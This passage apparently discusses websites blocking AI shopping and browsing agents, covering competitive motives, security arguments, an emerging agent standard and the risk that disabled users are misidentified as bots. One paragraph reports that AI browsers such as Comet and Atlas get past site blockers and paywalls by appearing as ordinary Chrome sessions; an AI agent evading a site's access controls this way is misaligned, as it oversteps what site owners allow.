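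Websites sometimes block agents without such a motive. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, says that Amazon deliberately blocked Meta's Muse, while Walmart's ordinary anti-bot checks stopped agents by accident even though Walmart was a partner. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and other companies have started developing an open standard for agents to deal with businesses. Meta has also restricted other companies' AI chatbots in WhatsApp, and AEI notes that the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into those restrictions.

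One way to judge a platform's security argument for blocking a competitor's agent is to check whether the platform applies the same rules to its own agent. If the competitor's agent signs its requests, accepts a spending cap and waits for the customer to confirm payments, most of the fraud concern is gone. A platform that still blocks the agent may be protecting its advertising or market position. Those may be legitimate commercial reasons, but the platform shouldn't present them as security.

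Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI browsers sneak past blockers and paywalls* explains that Comet and Atlas look like ordinary Chrome sessions in a website's records, so a site that tries to block them may also block human readers.

Disabled users may be more likely to be mistaken for agents. Someone who uses a keyboard or a switch instead of a mouse may click a button without any pointer movement, and dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once. Both are among the signs that Wang and colleagues used to recognise agents. Their human participants were all undergraduates, and their 2.58% false-positive rate comes from desktop records, not from tests with people who use assistive tools. The rate for those users is unknown and could be much higher.

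Some disabled people may use an agent as an assistive tool. A blind customer might find it easier to ask an agent for a delivery date than to search a badly designed portal with a screen reader. Under existing international accessibility guidelines, websites should offer an alternative to login steps that test memory or puzzle-solving. A website that blocks all automation after login could take away the agent's help, but it could preserve that help by instead requiring confirmation before payments, provided the confirmation is accessible.
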